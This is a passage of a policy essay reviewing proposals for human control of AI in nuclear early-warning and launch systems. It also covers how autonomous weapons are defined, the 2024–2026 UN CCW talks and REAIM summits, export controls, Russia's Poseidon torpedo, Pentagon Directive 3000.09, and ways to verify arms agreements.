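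Klare and Liang describe a warning algorithm that learns from thousands of simulated surprise attacks and picks up patterns that mean nothing in real life. It might then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. Testing would help less than it seems, because testers who used similar simulations could easily miss the fault.

Bugos does not say which tasks leading up to a launch decision should be off limits to AI, but her former colleagues do. Klare and Liang want nuclear powers to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. They call this separation a "firebreak", a word Bugos uses for the people themselves. Kimball would also bar AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds independent audits and regular reports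 by military officials. A firebreak would stop a false alarm from passing automatically into the launch system, but an officer who believed the alarm could still pass it on. The officer would therefore need other evidence and enough time to check the alarm.

To make these ideas more specific, the association began a project called Firebreaks in February 2026 with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, in response to a call from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* promises a "comprehensive menu of specific options" for AI safety and security in nuclear operations. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The Shenzhen understanding does not yet specify how to do so.

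## Limits on autonomous weapons

The pledges on nuclear launches do not cover most weapons. Bugos considers separate limits for lethal autonomous weapons, and names China, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main developers of these weapons.

### Defining an autonomous weapon

Bugos defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, a definition taken from a 2021 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. A person launches the weapon or switches it on. Its sensors then compare the surroundings with a general "target profile", such as the signals of an air-defense radar, and a match triggers the attack. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

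Two weapons described by Klare (2019) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* show that the wording makes a practical difference. Israel's Harpy drone can circle for several hours searching for enemy radars to destroy, so it clearly fits. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun can fire by itself at planes and missiles attacking a ship, but it cannot search for targets, and operators are always there to take over. Klare does not count it as fully autonomous. Under the Red Cross definition, it is probably an autonomous weapon whenever it fires by itself, and a landmine arguably is too.

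Bugos also describes an alternative, drawn from the political scientist Frank Sauer, that puts less weight on technical features and more on whether a machine has autonomy in its critical functions, chiefly selecting and attacking targets. Governments could then examine how people and machines divide the work, and whether meaningful human control is being lost, without first agreeing on which software or sensors make a weapon autonomous. The two approaches are closer than Bugos suggests, since the Red Cross definition already describes what a weapon does, without mentioning AI.

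Bugos thinks a technical definition is hard to settle on because AI is a vague category with many military uses. Software could also add autonomy to almost any weapon, including future ones, which could undermine any definition governments had agreed on. She still wants governments to look for a definition because they need to understand a technology before they can limit it effectively.

### Human control and the two-tier approach

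One norm Bugos suggests would require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. Even when a weapon picks its own targets, a person can exercise control before the launch or keep the power to call off an attack. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone over an empty stretch of sea for an hour has a good deal of control, even though nobody approves the individual strike, but would have much less if the same drone were released over a city for a day.

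She also suggests general rules on accountability. Klare points out that fighters have armed ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins, which makes them almost impossible to tell from civilian vehicles. If a drone destroys the wrong truck, the fault could lie with the commander, the programmers or the officials who approved the weapon. A rule that assigned responsibility in advance would give them a reason to be careful, but Bugos does not say who should bear it.

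The two-tier approach, which Bugos attributes to France, would ban autonomous weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous features. The ban would probably affect very few weapons, because armed forces have little use for weapons they cannot direct at all. The Harpy, which a person sends to a chosen area, would be regulated rather than banned, so the approach's effect would depend almost entirely on how strict the regulations are. The Red Cross proposed a broader ban in 2021, covering weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people.

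These limits are mainly about the laws of war, whereas Bugos is mainly concerned with nuclear escalation. Klare gives an example of how vessels with no crew could provoke a nuclear launch without harming a civilian or even carrying a weapon. In 2016 the United States launched *Sea Hunter*, a 132-foot uncrewed vessel, to search for submarines and report their positions. If a pack of such vessels were chasing a submarine armed with nuclear missiles, the submarine's captain might launch the missiles for fear of losing them.

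Participants in Bugos's workshops suggested rules better suited to this danger, which would limit what drones may do near nuclear forces. For example, drones could be barred from flying over missile silos or traveling close to the possible location of nuclear-armed submarines. Other countries could see some violations themselves. The submarine rule would be awkward, though, because a government that told others which waters to avoid would be hinting at where its submarines were.

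### Export controls

Bugos considers widening three voluntary arrangements to cover drones and autonomous weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, with 35 participating countries, lists controlled missiles and uncrewed systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42, lists conventional arms, as well as technologies with both civilian and military uses, including lasers, computers and radar. Governments could add components of autonomous weapons to either arrangement's lists. They could also revise the Hague Code of Conduct, which has 143 participating countries and consists of broad principles and confidence-building measures on ballistic missiles.

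She says these arrangements cannot be enforced effectively and can alienate the countries left outside. She also mentions a new regime with selected members and stricter rules for refusing exports, which would probably make the resentment worse.

Of the four main developers Bugos names, China and Israel do not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia belongs to both, and because both work by consensus, it could block additions to their control lists. Export lists also do not limit what a country builds for itself. These lists work better for jet engines than for software, which a seller can copy and send electronically.

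### The Poseidon torpedo

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean without a crew. Bugos says a treaty to succeed New START could cover it, but experts disagree on whether the treaty should count each Poseidon as a deployed strategic warhead or regulate its AI.

Counting Poseidon torpedoes under a treaty would limit their number whatever software they carried, and inspectors have long experience of counting nuclear weapons. It would not affect what a Poseidon does after launch, including whether anyone can call it back. It also might not do much to discourage Russia from deploying them. If a new treaty kept New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, a hypothetical 30 Poseidons would use about 2 percent of Russia's allowance.

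A rule on the AI in Russia's Poseidon torpedo could require a person to approve the launch and the target, and could also apply to uncrewed submarines without nuclear weapons. But it would not limit how many Poseidons Russia could build. Inspectors would need access to the software, which Russia could change after they left. A requirement that operators be able to stop the torpedo would be hard to meet because radio signals travel poorly through seawater.

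Poseidon is also probably not an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross sense. If a person chooses a port as the target and the torpedo finds its own way there, only the navigation is autonomous. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover it. Counting the torpedoes seems a better place to start, with a rule on the AI added if Russia enables the torpedo to choose among targets such as moving ships.

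### The UN talks and the REAIM summits

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings began in 2014, and the treaty's members set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Bugos says these focused more on humanitarian law and ethics, and that the group had "not had much output since then", which was a fair judgment in May 2023.

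Later that year the group received a new mandate to draft, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), had roughly two tiers. Countries were not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, and were to keep any others under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The first tier added little, since using such weapons would already be illegal.

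Support for negotiating a treaty on the basis of the draft grew from over 40 countries at the start of a session in March 2026 to over 70 by the end of the week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. Delegates at UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* recalled that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had set the end of 2026 as their target for a binding treaty.

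The experts adopted their report on September 4. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) welcomed it as an agreement among all 128 CCW members on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons. It includes a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on reducing risk and on accountability. Bugos had thought an agreed description of these weapons worth seeking.

It is less clear how much the agreement would limit anyone. In August the ICRC (2026) had called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and warned governments not to weaken it. At a meeting the week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each country should decide how to exercise human control,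 according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If each government may define human control for itself, the norm Bugos wanted becomes very weak.

The CCW review conference, from November 16 to 20, had to decide what came next. According to the Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the talks ended. Løvold favors a treaty and is harsh on both countries, but the changes in the wording support much of the criticism.

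A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left the instrument's legal status undecided. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

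The CCW talks have therefore made progress since Bugos wrote, but any member can still block a treaty. Some campaigners want governments to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. China, Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and the main developers of autonomous weapons would probably also stay out of a treaty made the same way.

The REAIM summits on military AI are not an easy substitute, because they produce only nonbinding statements and support among the major powers has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. China declined the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country signed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and only 35 of the 85 governments attending did. The United States and Russia also opposed two UN resolutions calling for more scrutiny of the risks of military AI,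 but a General Assembly committee passed both by a large majority, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology*.

### The Pentagon's rules

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Klare quotes its requirement that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use in the field. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

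The January 2023 revision mostly clarified the 2012 policy. It kept the rule on human judgment, added a requirement to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and created a working group to help with the senior reviews. It also exempted from those reviews some weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles under an operator's supervision.

Bugos proposes that the five nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty explain their AI strategies to one another, and she cites the directive as the kind of document each could publish. This makes it an example of openness more than of restraint, since another government could match it with an equally permissive policy. Rivals would still learn from such policies who has to approve a weapon and what testing it needs.

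Bugos is less satisfied with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy of June 2022. She quotes Emelia Probasco, an analyst at Georgetown University, who found its ethical principles "not sufficient for implementing responsible AI principles" from development and purchasing through to military operations. A principle such as "traceable" gives an engineer or purchasing officer little guidance until someone defines what they must record.

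OpenAI's February 2026 agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon still cited the 2023 version of the directive, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the directive since. The Arms Control Association describes newly proposed rules that would emphasize human judgment and responsibility while endorsing the Pentagon's adoption of military AI. It also reports that the Pentagon used an AI program to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to attack them. If a person approves each strike, that program is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition or the Pentagon's, even if the person has little time to question its choices.

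### Agreements without verification

Bugos strongly prefers agreements that countries can verify, but argues that unverifiable ones can still reduce miscalculation and escalation. One of her examples is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea, which followed several dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Each side could see how the other's ships behaved, and neither had much to gain from an accidental collision. Rules on where drones may go could work similarly.

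A limit on autonomy is hard to trust because a drone that needs a person's approval to attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Governments would also be tempted to cheat, because an autonomous drone can keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link. José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender, writing for the Arms Control Association, argues that governments cannot demonstrate the human control they promise over nuclear systems while those systems remain fully classified.

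The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one partial solution in 2013. Armed forces would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's order, and give an international body a digital fingerprint of it. If another country later alleged that a machine had acted alone, the accused government could release the record for inspectors to check against the fingerprint. This would expose later changes to the record, but it would not reveal unrecorded attacks or show whether the operator had thought about the order before giving it.
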